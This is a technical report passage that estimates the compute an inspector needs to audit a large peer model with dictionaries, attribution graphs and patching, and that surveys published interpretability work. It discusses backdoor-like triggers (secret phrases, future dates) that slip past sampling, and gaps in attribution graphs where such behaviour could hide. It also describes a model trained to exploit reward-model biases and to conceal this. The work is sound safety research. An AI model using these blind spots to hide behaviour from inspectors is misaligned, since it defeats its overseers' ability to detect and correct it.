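Researchers have since trained dictionaries for more open models, though not for much larger ones. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. The largest dense model has 27 billion parameters and about 80,000 latents in each of its 64 layers, or 5 million in one full set. The largest mixture-of-experts model has 35 billion parameters in total, but its residual stream has 2,048 numbers, compared with 5,120 in the dense model. Each of its latents therefore needs two-fifths as much arithmetic as one in the dense model.

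*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, but on only one of that model's 80 layers, with 32,768 latents and 5 million activations, or about 150 activations per latent. Transcoder work has been similarly limited in scale. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used existing transcoders to trace the internal workings of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and studied the 32-billion-parameter model only through its behaviour.

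No public set of dictionaries seems to cover every layer of a model with more than 35 billion parameters. The reference model is nearly 30 times that size.

### How much text each latent needs

The number of presentations per latent, r, affects training compute as directly as the width of the model does. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates two quantities that earlier work had usually varied together: the number of unique activations an SAE sees and the total number of presentations. For example, an analyst who stores 20 million unique activations and trains on each of them 64 times makes 1.28 billion presentations. Storage depends on the number of unique activations, while training compute depends on the total number of presentations.

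Researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using four dictionary sizes (about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents), three total budgets for each size, and eight numbers of unique activations for each budget. Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of unique activations rose, then levelled off. At the largest budget, the smallest dictionary needed between 20 and 40 million unique activations to come within half a percentage point of its best result. This threshold doubled each time the dictionary size doubled, so it was roughly 1,200 to 2,400 unique activations per latent for all four sizes.

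Beyond that point, reusing old activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones, so Koriagin and colleagues could cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. For the smallest dictionary at the largest budget, storage fell from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes.

The same experiments show that training beyond 2,000 presentations per latent improves a dictionary. The one with 64,000 latents explained 66.5 per cent of the variance after about 2,000 presentations per latent, 70.0 per cent after 10,000 and 70.3 per cent after 20,000. Lieberum and colleagues used about 61,000 for their 131,072-latent dictionaries and 15,000 for those with a million latents. Gao and colleagues used 2,500 for GPT-4, which is near the low end of published practice, but their dictionary was the largest in the three projects.

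One finding suggests that training would take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until they stopped improving and found that the number of tokens needed grew only as F^0.65 for GPT-4. Ten times as many latents would then take about 45 times as much compute, instead of 100 times. They added that this trend must eventually break down, because the number of tokens that give each latent any training signal would shrink towards zero.

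All these results use average reconstruction error, which is a poor guide to rare features. Koriagin and colleagues point out that replaying stored activations cannot introduce a feature that is absent from them. If the activations were independent, a feature with frequency p would be missing from a store of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. The number of activations needed also depends on how much loss is acceptable. At the middle budget, lowering the accepted loss from half a percentage point to a quarter doubled that number for three of the four dictionary sizes.

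### The bill for the reference model

Suppose the inspector trains one dictionary in each of the reference model's 100 layers, with 2,000 presentations per latent and a different activation each time. With d = 30,000, the total is

100 × 12 × 30,000 × 2,000 × F² = 7.2 × 10^10 × F² FLOP.

| Latents per layer | Activations per layer | Compute for 100 layers (FLOP) | Cost ratio | Time on the hypothetical cluster | Storage per layer |
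|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 2 × 10^10 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 0.015 | 2.1 days | 1.2 PB |
| 10^8 | 2 × 10^11 | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 208 days | 12 PB |
| 10^9 | 2 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^28 | 150 | 57 years | 120 PB |

The times are for a cluster that can divide the work evenly among all its chips. They could be longer if there is a limit on how many training steps can run at once.

The dictionaries in the first row are easily feasible to train for a peer, but they have slightly fewer latents per layer than the 12 million live ones in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which had no latents for about two-fifths of London's boroughs. Training the dictionaries in the second row takes more compute than training the peer did. Those in the third row are infeasible for a peer.

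A dictionary would need 10^11 latents, by the frequency rule, to find a phrase that occurs 800 times in the peer's training text. The compute ratio would be 1.5 million, and training would require 2 × 10^14 activations, more than the 8 × 10^13 tokens in the training text.

Using 10,000 presentations per latent instead of 2,000 raises compute fivefold, and the compute ratios become 0.075, 7.5 and 750. Storage need not change, because the inspector can replay the same activations five times. Training three SAEs and a transcoder in each layer, as in Gemma Scope 2, multiplies compute by about four. Training several versions with different sparsity would multiply it again.

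#### Storage

Each activation consists of 30,000 numbers and takes 60 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so storing 2 × 10^11 activations from one layer takes 12 petabytes. Storing all 100 layers at once would take 1,200 petabytes, about 11 times what Gemma Scope 2 stored.

The inspector could avoid this by handling one layer at a time and reusing the disks, but would then have to run the peer over the text 100 times. Each full pass takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so 100 passes take at most 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a cost ratio of 0.08. Stopping each pass at the layer being handled would cut that by about half. Either figure is small next to 1.5, so storage is mainly a matter of convenience for dictionaries this large.

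Replaying stored activations saves very little compute in this example, because running the reference model on one token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, while training 100 dictionaries of 10^8 latents on the results takes 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 1,800 times as much. Replay can save a lot in small experiments. For example, running Llama-3.1 8B on one token takes about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, about 20 times as much as training a 16,000-latent SAE on the resulting activation.

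#### How far the estimate reaches beyond the data

Koriagin and colleagues' largest dictionary has about 128,000 latents. The dictionaries in the table have roughly 80, 800 and 8,000 times as many, for a layer seven times as wide. The researchers used single training runs at one main sparsity setting, and warned that predictions became less accurate for large dictionaries with too little training. But the levelling off also appeared in other layers, in Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and with mathematical text and Python code.

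GPT-4's dictionary provides evidence nearer the scale of these estimates, since it has more latents than the table's first row and used a similar number of presentations for each. But it was a single run, chosen for other reasons, so it is weak evidence on whether 2,000 presentations are enough. The estimate for 10^7 latents is probably right to within a factor of ten. At 10^9, the F² rule itself is a guess. If features are curves that keep absorbing latents, no number in the table is guaranteed to give the coverage the frequency rule implies.

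### Ways to reduce the compute

A standard SAE multiplies every activation by both full tables of weights, even though almost all latents are off. Sparse kernels, which are programs that skip the zeros, avoid much of this work. Once the encoder has found the few hundred active latents, the decoder uses only their directions, and in most versions the backward pass updates only their weights.

Sparse kernels still have to run the encoder's forward pass for every latent, because the highest readings aren't known in advance. This pass takes 2dF of the 12dF FLOP per activation, so sparse kernels can reduce compute at most about sixfold, or fivefold if the program already skips the unnecessary part of the backward pass. At the sixfold limit, the compute ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.25 for 10^8 latents per layer, and from 150 to 25 for 10^9.

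Actual savings are smaller, since chips fetch scattered rows of a table less efficiently than they multiply whole tables. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, timed several methods of training a cross-layer transcoder on 128 GPUs. Their best sparse method reduced the time per step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a factor of 2.9. Dividing the weights better among the GPUs accounted for a factor of 1.9, even without skipping any zeros.

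Saving more compute requires the encoder to skip latents too. A mixture-of-experts dictionary divides the latents into groups, and a small router sends each activation to one or a few of them. With 100 groups and one group per activation, the encoder's arithmetic falls almost a hundredfold. Combined with sparse kernels, this could in principle reduce the compute ratio for 10^9 latents per layer from 150 to about 0.25.

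That figure depends on the router sending every occurrence of a feature to the same group. If it spreads them over ten groups, the dictionary needs ten copies of the feature, and each copy trains on a tenth of the examples. This wastes latents on common features, and a rare feature may have too few examples in any group to get a latent at all. An activation also mixes many features, and the router has to choose between groups when those features belong to different ones. Routing doesn't change the memory needed, since a dictionary of 10^9 latents still has 6 × 10^13 numbers for each layer.

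Inspectors can also start from a dictionary trained earlier. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the dictionaries for the original versions and trained them further on chat data. This converged faster than training from scratch, and earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most latents carry over after chat training. An inspector with dictionaries for one version of a peer could update them for the next version using less compute than training new ones.

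Starting from an existing dictionary doesn't help with the first analysis of an unfamiliar model, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same directions for the same features. It could also be misleading after an update, because the dictionary will describe the new version mostly in terms of the old features, while a hidden behaviour added in the update may depend on features the dictionary has never contained.

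### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder for one MLP layer takes about as much compute to train as an SAE of the same size. Its encoder takes d inputs and its decoder produces d outputs, so the formula is again 12dFT. The skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 add a direct linear path from input to output, so that they don't use latents for the linear part of the MLP's computation. In the reference model, this path would add 30,000² weights per layer, less than 0.2 per cent of the weights in a transcoder with 10^7 latents.

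Cross-layer transcoders are much larger. A latent in layer 1 of the reference model can write to all 100 layers, so it needs 100 directions. A latent in layer 2 needs 99, and so on down to one. With L layers and F latents in each, the number of weights is

dF × L for the encoders, and dF × L(L + 1)/2 for the decoders.

At L = 100, the total is 5,150dF weights, about 26 times the 200dF in 100 separate transcoders. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the total. With 10^7 latents per layer and standard dense training, the compute ratio rises from 0.015 to 0.39. With 10^8 latents per layer, it would be 39.

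McDougall and colleagues avoided most of this extra compute by using sparse kernels. Nearly all the additional weights are in the decoders, where only active latents need arithmetic, so with these kernels the compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also initialised the cross-layer model from dictionaries trained on single layers. They went through the layers in order, choosing latents from each dictionary and excluding similar ones in later layers, so that the model didn't begin with many copies of one concept.

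These methods don't reduce the number of weights. McDougall and colleagues spread the decoders over many chips and mostly avoided splitting the text among separate groups of chips, because such groups must keep exchanging corrections for all the weights. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained a partial substitute, crosscoders that describe the activations of just four layers together.

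For the reference model, memory could be a harder limit than arithmetic. A CLT with 10^7 latents per layer has about 1.5 × 10^15 weights, 1,500 times as many as the model. At two bytes each, they take 3.1 PB. Adam, the usual training method, stores two more numbers for every weight, which brings the total to at least 9.3 PB. If each of the hypothetical cluster's 100,000 chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, like an H100, the cluster has only 8 PB. The inspector would need a smaller CLT, a larger cluster, or a way to store some of the weights elsewhere.

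#### Published GPU-hours

The reported compute for small models is modest, and it varies for reasons that have little to do with the formula. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on Nvidia's A100 for an SAE on one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 352 hours for an SAE trained on the same text for a slightly smaller model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), most transcoders for a single layer took about 3 hours on an H200, and training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours. Experiments on one layer of the same model took about 300 hours, so trying out settings can take more GPU time than the final training. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used about 800 hours on the newer B200, including debugging.

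*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that training a CLT took 41 H100-hours for GPT-2 and 141 for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama CLT had 65,536 latents per layer and trained on 307 million tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP for this run, or 26 H100-hours at the speed assumed for the hypothetical cluster. The real run took more than five times as long, whereas Gemma Scope's single-layer training was efficient. The times estimated for the reference model may therefore be too short for CLTs unless the engineering is very good.

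Zhuo and colleagues trained a larger CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion tokens. Their step times imply about 4,900 GPU-hours with the best sparse method and 14,200 with the dense method, if each timed step processes 8,192 tokens. The CLT has about 94 billion weights, more than 11 times as many as the model. Dense training takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens.

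With that much compute, the dictionary left 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues found that this share fell in proportion to F^−0.16, where F is the number of latents, over a fourfold range of sizes, so halving it would take about 76 times as many latents. The dense cost ratio would then be about 0.08 if 3.2 billion tokens are still enough to train a dictionary that large, or about 6 if the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

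## Tracing attribution graphs across many inputs

The analyst builds a separate attribution graph for each input, so the compute for this stage depends on the number and length of the inputs.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method that most later work builds on. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

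### Building the graph for one prompt

The analyst first replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, or with a CLT, as Ameisen and colleagues did. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention but has latents in place of the MLP neurons. It is only a rough copy. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time on prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence.

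The next two steps make the replacement model's output exactly match the original model's on a single prompt, though not on others. First, the analyst runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns (the numbers that set how much each token takes from each earlier token) and the factors that rescale the residual stream at each layer. The replacement model uses these recorded values instead of computing its own. Second, the analyst adds a constant, called an error term, to the transcoders' reconstruction of each MLP's output to make it equal the true output.

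With attention frozen, everything between one latent's output and another's input is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. For a source latent s and a target latent t,

contribution of s to t = f_s × (d_s · g_t)

where f_s is the strength of s and d_s is the direction it writes. The vector g_t gives the change in t's reading for a small addition to the residual stream at the place where s writes. In a CLT, s writes a different direction to each layer, so the analyst adds up these products over all the layers between s and t.

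The analyst finds g_t by passing t's encoder weights backwards through the frozen attention layers. The pass skips the MLPs because the transcoders replace them. One backward pass from t gives g_t at every earlier layer and token, and therefore the contributions of all the sources. Building the whole graph takes one pass for each active latent, plus a few for the most likely output tokens.

The contributions add up to t's reading. Suppose a latent for Texas has a reading of 5, with 3.5 coming from latents for Dallas, 1 from a latent for "state" and 0.5 from error terms. The analyst can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the third, because error terms have no inputs.

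Most edges hardly matter, so the last step is pruning. The analyst replaces every edge by its absolute size and rescales the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A is the table of these rescaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length, since A² covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths and so on. Ameisen and colleagues kept the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remained. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

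### What the graphs showed

Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million latents across all of Haiku's layers. On an average token, 235 of these latents were active. They asked the model to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas fed latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to favour "Austin". Dallas latents also contributed directly to Austin latents, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step inference. When the model added 36 and 59, one path produced the approximate size of the answer and another produced its last digit.

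Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method had worked on them. They estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even in those cases their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Even after pruning, the graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which makes them hard to read. The researchers simplified them by grouping similar latents by hand. In a graph for an invented acronym, for instance, they grouped three latents that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only its first letter mattered for the acronym.

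Pruning a graph more heavily makes it easier to read but leaves more out. Ameisen and colleagues measured the loss with a completeness score, which is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Anything pruned counts as error. For another acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 scored 0.70 and one of 27 scored 0.58.

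### What the graphs leave out

A graph can have a high completeness score even when much of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt, because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the input at each step is error, only 59 per cent of the influence is still traceable after five steps. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through latents. Zhuo and colleagues computed both scores for their Qwen3-8B CLT on 100 prompts, without pruning. Completeness averaged 0.90 but replacement only 0.62, so about 38 per cent of the influence on the output began at error terms.

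The gap is larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had caused the refusal. This is a concern for an inspector because a hidden behaviour may well have an unusual trigger.

#### Attention

The most serious omission is attention. A graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. For example, if a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because attention copies the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph only shows "Sally" leading to "Sally". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the question but left out how the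 model had picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

They suggested tracing attention through pairs of latents. The model computes how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying a vector from the first token by a vector from the second. Each vector is roughly a sum of contributions from latents, so the product is a sum over pairs. The number of pairs makes this difficult. Halfway up the reference model, with 50 active latents per layer, each token has about 2,500 active latents below it. Each attention layer has 200 heads working in parallel, and at that depth a single head has about 6 million pairs for every two tokens. Over the whole model, a 100-token prompt has about 8 × 10^14 pairs.

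Multiplying them all out takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which is little compared with the compute needed for the graph itself. But the result is over 10,000 times as many numbers as the graph has edges, and a person or a program has to sort them. The count also leaves out latents whose output reached either token through earlier attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues also suspected that several heads might jointly perform one task, in which case studying a single head could be misleading. They thought that dictionaries trained on attention layers could make the pairs more manageable.

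#### Latents that stay off

A graph includes only active latents, but a model's answer can also depend on a latent being off. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer about a name it only half recognises, the analyst needs to know what turned the "can't answer" latents off, but the graph leaves them out because they are inactive. They were found by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. An analyst can add an inactive latent to a graph, but has to suspect its role first, and a large dictionary has tens of millions of latents.

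### Whether a graph matches the model

The replacement model gives the same output as the original on the traced prompt because the error terms correct any difference, but it could still reach that output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same small change inside both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got much worse over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse than small ones. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain, and a larger dictionary may not help.

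CLTs can hide intermediate steps in a model's computation. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders, one set per layer, contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The CLT replaced the whole path with latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and little is lost if the model is only repeating the same information from layer to layer. But in the ordinary transcoders' graph, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about how the model reached its answer.

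Zhuo and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Georg Lange and co-authors that training rewards CLTs for learning unfaithful circuits. One reason is that training limits the number of active latents, and a latent that writes to thirty layers counts only once, while a chain of thirty latents counts thirty times. A CLT can therefore score better by having an early latent predict the result of a long computation than by reproducing each step.

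Zhuo and colleagues' own CLT fits this argument. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest latents per token across all 36 layers, and their distribution among layers is learned in training. The third layer had 13.8 active latents per token and the last layer only 0.9, so latents from earlier layers had to make up most of the last layer's output. A graph from this CLT would tend to place the causes of that output too early in the model.

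It isn't clear that ordinary transcoders are more faithful overall. When Ameisen and colleagues repeated their comparison using ordinary transcoders, the cosine similarities were about the same as for CLTs. Effect sizes were more accurate after one layer, but the errors then grew slightly faster. Ordinary transcoders also explained less. On one prompt from a patent text, their replacement score was 0.37, compared with 0.61 for a CLT with the same total number of latents.

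### Compute for one graph

Suppose the reference model's transcoders have 50 active latents per layer on each token. A 100-token prompt then has

100 tokens × 100 layers × 50 latents = 5 × 10^5 nodes.

Passing a signal back through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for the whole prompt. The full graph needs one pass per node, which takes 10^20 FLOP in total. That is half a million times as much as running the model on the prompt, but the hypothetical cluster could do it in 2.5 seconds.

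The figure could be about a hundred times lower. The backward passes skip the MLPs, which hold two-thirds of the parameters, and with attention frozen they also skip the weights that compute the attention patterns. That leaves a sixth of the parameters, and a backward pass from a latent halfway up the model covers only half the layers. There may also be fewer latents to trace, since 50 per layer comes to 5,000 per token, far more than the 235 for Haiku or the 360 in Zhuo and colleagues' CLT.

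Using fewer latents leaves only modestly more of the model unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 active latents per layer and found that the unexplained share of variance fell as k^−0.13, where k is the number per layer. If this trend held up to 50, going from 10 to 50 would take five times as many backward passes but reduce the unexplained share by only about a fifth. The calculations below keep the higher figure of 10^20 FLOP.

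Published studies have used far less compute than this. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open library for finding these graphs in *Circuit-Tracer*, and another library, CLT-Forge, also trains CLTs. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer for their Qwen-3 study. The experiments, which included up to 100 rhyming couplets per model, need about a day on one H200 and 3 terabytes of disk. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical cluster's chips, a day is about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or a third of the compute needed for one full graph of the reference model.

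#### Long inputs

The compute for a full graph grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a prompt that is ten times as long has ten times as many nodes and each backward pass takes ten times as much compute. The last column of the table shows the compute for a graph if the analyst traces only 5,000 nodes.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Nodes | Full graph (FLOP) | Time on the hypothetical cluster | Graph capped at 5,000 nodes (FLOP) |
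|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10^5 | 10^20 | 2.5 seconds | 10^18 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^6 | 10^22 | 4 minutes | 10^19 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 10^24 | 7 hours | 10^20 |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 10^26 | 29 days | 10^21 |

A full graph of one 100,000-token transcript would take about a fifth of the compute used to train the model. This excludes the extra arithmetic for attention on long texts, which could add up to 30 per cent. Storage would also be a problem. About a quarter of all pairs of nodes can have an edge, because a node can influence only nodes in later layers, and never those at earlier tokens. At two bytes per edge, the 100-token graph takes about 125 gigabytes and the 100,000-token graph about 125 petabytes, which is more than Gemma Scope 2 stored in total.

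#### Capping the number of nodes

Ameisen and colleagues avoid most of this by building the graph outwards from the output. They run backward passes from the nodes that contribute most to the output, update their estimates of which nodes matter most, and repeat until they reach a chosen number of nodes. The compute then grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. With 5,000 nodes, this cuts the compute by a factor of 100 for a 100-token prompt and 100,000 for a 100,000-token prompt.

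Part of that saving disappears when the analyst wants to explain a whole response, because each capped graph is specific to one output token. A full graph already contains the edges between all the active latents, so each further output token needs only one more pass. For a transcript with 10,000 tokens written by the model, capped graphs for all of them take up to 10^25 FLOP, though many would need less because they share nodes.

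A cap can also drop important nodes. At 100,000 tokens, it keeps one node in 100,000. Many small contributions may matter together even if none ranks high enough to be kept. A latent is also easy to miss if the paths leading to it run through nodes that the analyst hasn't yet expanded. Lindsey and colleagues found that many active latents do something necessary but obvious, such as marking that a prompt is about numbers. These latents can strongly influence the output and take up places under the cap. A weak signal from one sentence early in a long transcript might be dropped, even though it could be what an inspector is looking for.

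### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a mechanism operates on a fraction p of all prompts. The chance that it operates on none of n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if an inspector traces n random prompts, reads every graph correctly and never sees the mechanism, they can be 95 per cent confident that it operates on less than about 3/n of all prompts.

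The table applies this to a system that answers a billion prompts a day, with 100 tokens per prompt.

| Prompts traced | Frequency could still be | Occurrences per day | Cost ratio, full graphs | Cost ratio, capped graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 | 210 | 2.1 |

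A peer could supply the 10^26 FLOP needed to trace a million full graphs, but a harmful behaviour that appeared in none of them could still occur up to 3,000 times a day. Published samples are much smaller. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts to evaluate their graphs because of the expense, and Zhuo and colleagues called 100 prompts a substantial evaluation.

The bound also assumes that the inspector recognises the mechanism whenever it appears. If the inspector recognises it only a quarter of the time, which is about how often Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, the bound rises to 12/n, or 12,000 occurrences a day after a million prompts. That holds only if the failures are random. A mechanism that works mainly through attention could be missing from every graph, and then no number of prompts would give a bound.

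Labelling mistakes are another source of failure. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several latents even for addition when they relied on text examples alone. They found these mistakes because they could check each latent against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one latent "the answer ends in 5", but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that using their methods and finding no problem in a model would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

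Random sampling is particularly bad at finding behaviour with a rare trigger. The frequency of such behaviour depends on who writes the prompts as well as on the model. If the trigger is a secret phrase, it may be absent from a billion ordinary prompts but appear in every prompt from the one person who knows it. If the trigger is a future date, no sample of past prompts contains it. Even a frequency below three in a billion is not very reassuring if a single occurrence could do serious harm.

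### Choosing prompts deliberately

An inspector can do better by searching for promising prompts first and tracing only those. Running the reference model and a set of dictionaries with 10^7 latents per layer on a 100-token prompt takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, mostly for the dictionaries' encoders. A billion prompts take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a cost ratio of 0.013. The inspector could then trace the million prompts with the rarest latents or the largest errors, which adds only 0.002 to the ratio if the graphs are capped. Prompts with large errors are worth including because a trigger too rare to have its own latent may show up as an error, although the graph won't explain it.

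Choosing prompts this way can make up for a smaller sample. If a mechanism is a thousand times as common among the chosen prompts as among ordinary ones, tracing a million chosen prompts is as good as tracing a billion random ones. The inspector has no general way to know this ratio, and it may be below 1 for a mechanism that leaves no unusual sign.

Comparing prompts in pairs can help to find hidden behaviour that isn't rare. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning that it did this. One latent for these biases was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. An inspector therefore wouldn't have needed a large sample of conversations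 to come across the latent.

This was an easier test than a real inspection because the researchers already knew the aim. The CLT's training text also included the fictional documents that had taught the model about the biases, which gave the CLT a good chance of learning a latent for them. Without such documents, an inspector might have no latent with a revealing label to start from.

### Merging graphs and reading circuits from the weights

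Each graph describes only one prompt, and an inspector would prefer a description that covers all prompts. Merging graphs from many prompts could provide one, but latents often differ between prompts even when the model seems to be doing the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. Merging therefore requires deciding which latents belong together, and the researchers found no automatic method that did this well enough.

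Another way is to work out the connections between latents directly from the weights, without any prompts. If latent s writes to the residual stream and latent t reads from it in a later layer, the strength of the direct connection is the sum of s's directions in the layers between them, multiplied by t's encoder weights:

V_st = (sum of s's directions before t) · e_t

Calculating every connection between latents takes little compute. With 10^7 latents per layer, the reference model has 10^9 latents and about 5 × 10^17 pairs in different layers. At 60,000 FLOP per pair, the total is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take the hypothetical cluster less than 13 minutes. Storing all the connections would take about 1,000 petabytes, so the inspector would have to keep only the strongest or recompute connections when needed.

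Most of these connections have no effect. So many latents share one residual stream that almost every pair is connected to some extent by accident, including pairs that are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 latents using about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest one in a million positive connections, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together. The direct connections also leave out everything that attention carries from one token to another.

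The researchers got clearer results by multiplying each connection by a measure of how strongly its two latents are active together:

V_st × E[f_s f_t] / E[f_t]

where E is the average over a large body of text. For a latent that makes the model say the name of a game, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to ultimate frisbee. Looking only at latents from a narrow area also helped, even without this weighting. Among the latents active on two-digit addition, the unweighted connections formed an orderly network in which latents for pairs of digits led to latents for the sums.

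Weighting connections by joint activity has a serious flaw for an inspector, because it can hide important connections. If a trigger never occurs in the text used for the averages, its latents are never active together with the latents for the behaviour it sets off, so the weighting removes the connection. Suppression is also a problem. When one latent reliably turns another off, the two are rarely active together, so even a very important connection looks unimportant.

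Connections that hold across prompts are still useful when the inspector already has a suspicious latent. Lindsey and colleagues looked at what feeds Haiku's latents for harmful requests and found latents for many specific kinds of harm. An inspector could do the same for a latent associated with deception, using the unweighted connections to avoid losing rare triggers. The inspector could then write prompts that activate the latents feeding it, and trace those prompts. This can produce prompts that a random sample would miss, provided the dictionary has latents for both the trigger and the behaviour.

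## Testing circuits by intervening on the model

Because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. To test it, the analyst changes part of the original model during a run and compares the new output with what the graph implies. If latents for Texas lead to the answer "Austin", removing them should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with latents for California should make "Sacramento" more likely.

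To ablate a latent, the analyst subtracts its contribution from the activation and lets the later layers recompute. This can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text, so a worse output may show only that the intervention damaged the model. Patching reduces this risk by taking the new value from a second prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as three runs. The analyst records the activations on an original prompt and on an altered one, then repeats one of those runs with a single component set to its value from the other. Putting an altered value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting an original value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

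The choice of second prompt, which supplies the patched values, affects what the test measures. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, points out that replacing a name with a random one changes the task, so the test shows how the model ranks the right name above a random name rather than how it produces the right name. The choice between zeroing and patching also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons and giving them values from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

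### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when the analyst ablates or patches everything else. Mueller and colleagues measure this as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the wrong one, and m(nothing) is its value when the analyst patches every component. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference, and 1 means that it matches the model. Scores above 1 are possible because some components work against the right answer.

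A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backup components that normally have no effect. This differs from Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score for graphs. A circuit is minimal if every component in it is necessary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which no circuit is faithful, complete and minimal at once. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so it always equals X. The circuit containing only A is faithful, since the output still equals X with B fixed at 0. It is also minimal, because removing A as well would fix the output at 0. But it is incomplete, because it omits B, which keeps the full model working when A is ablated. The circuit containing both components is faithful and complete but not minimal, because either component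 is enough to produce the output.

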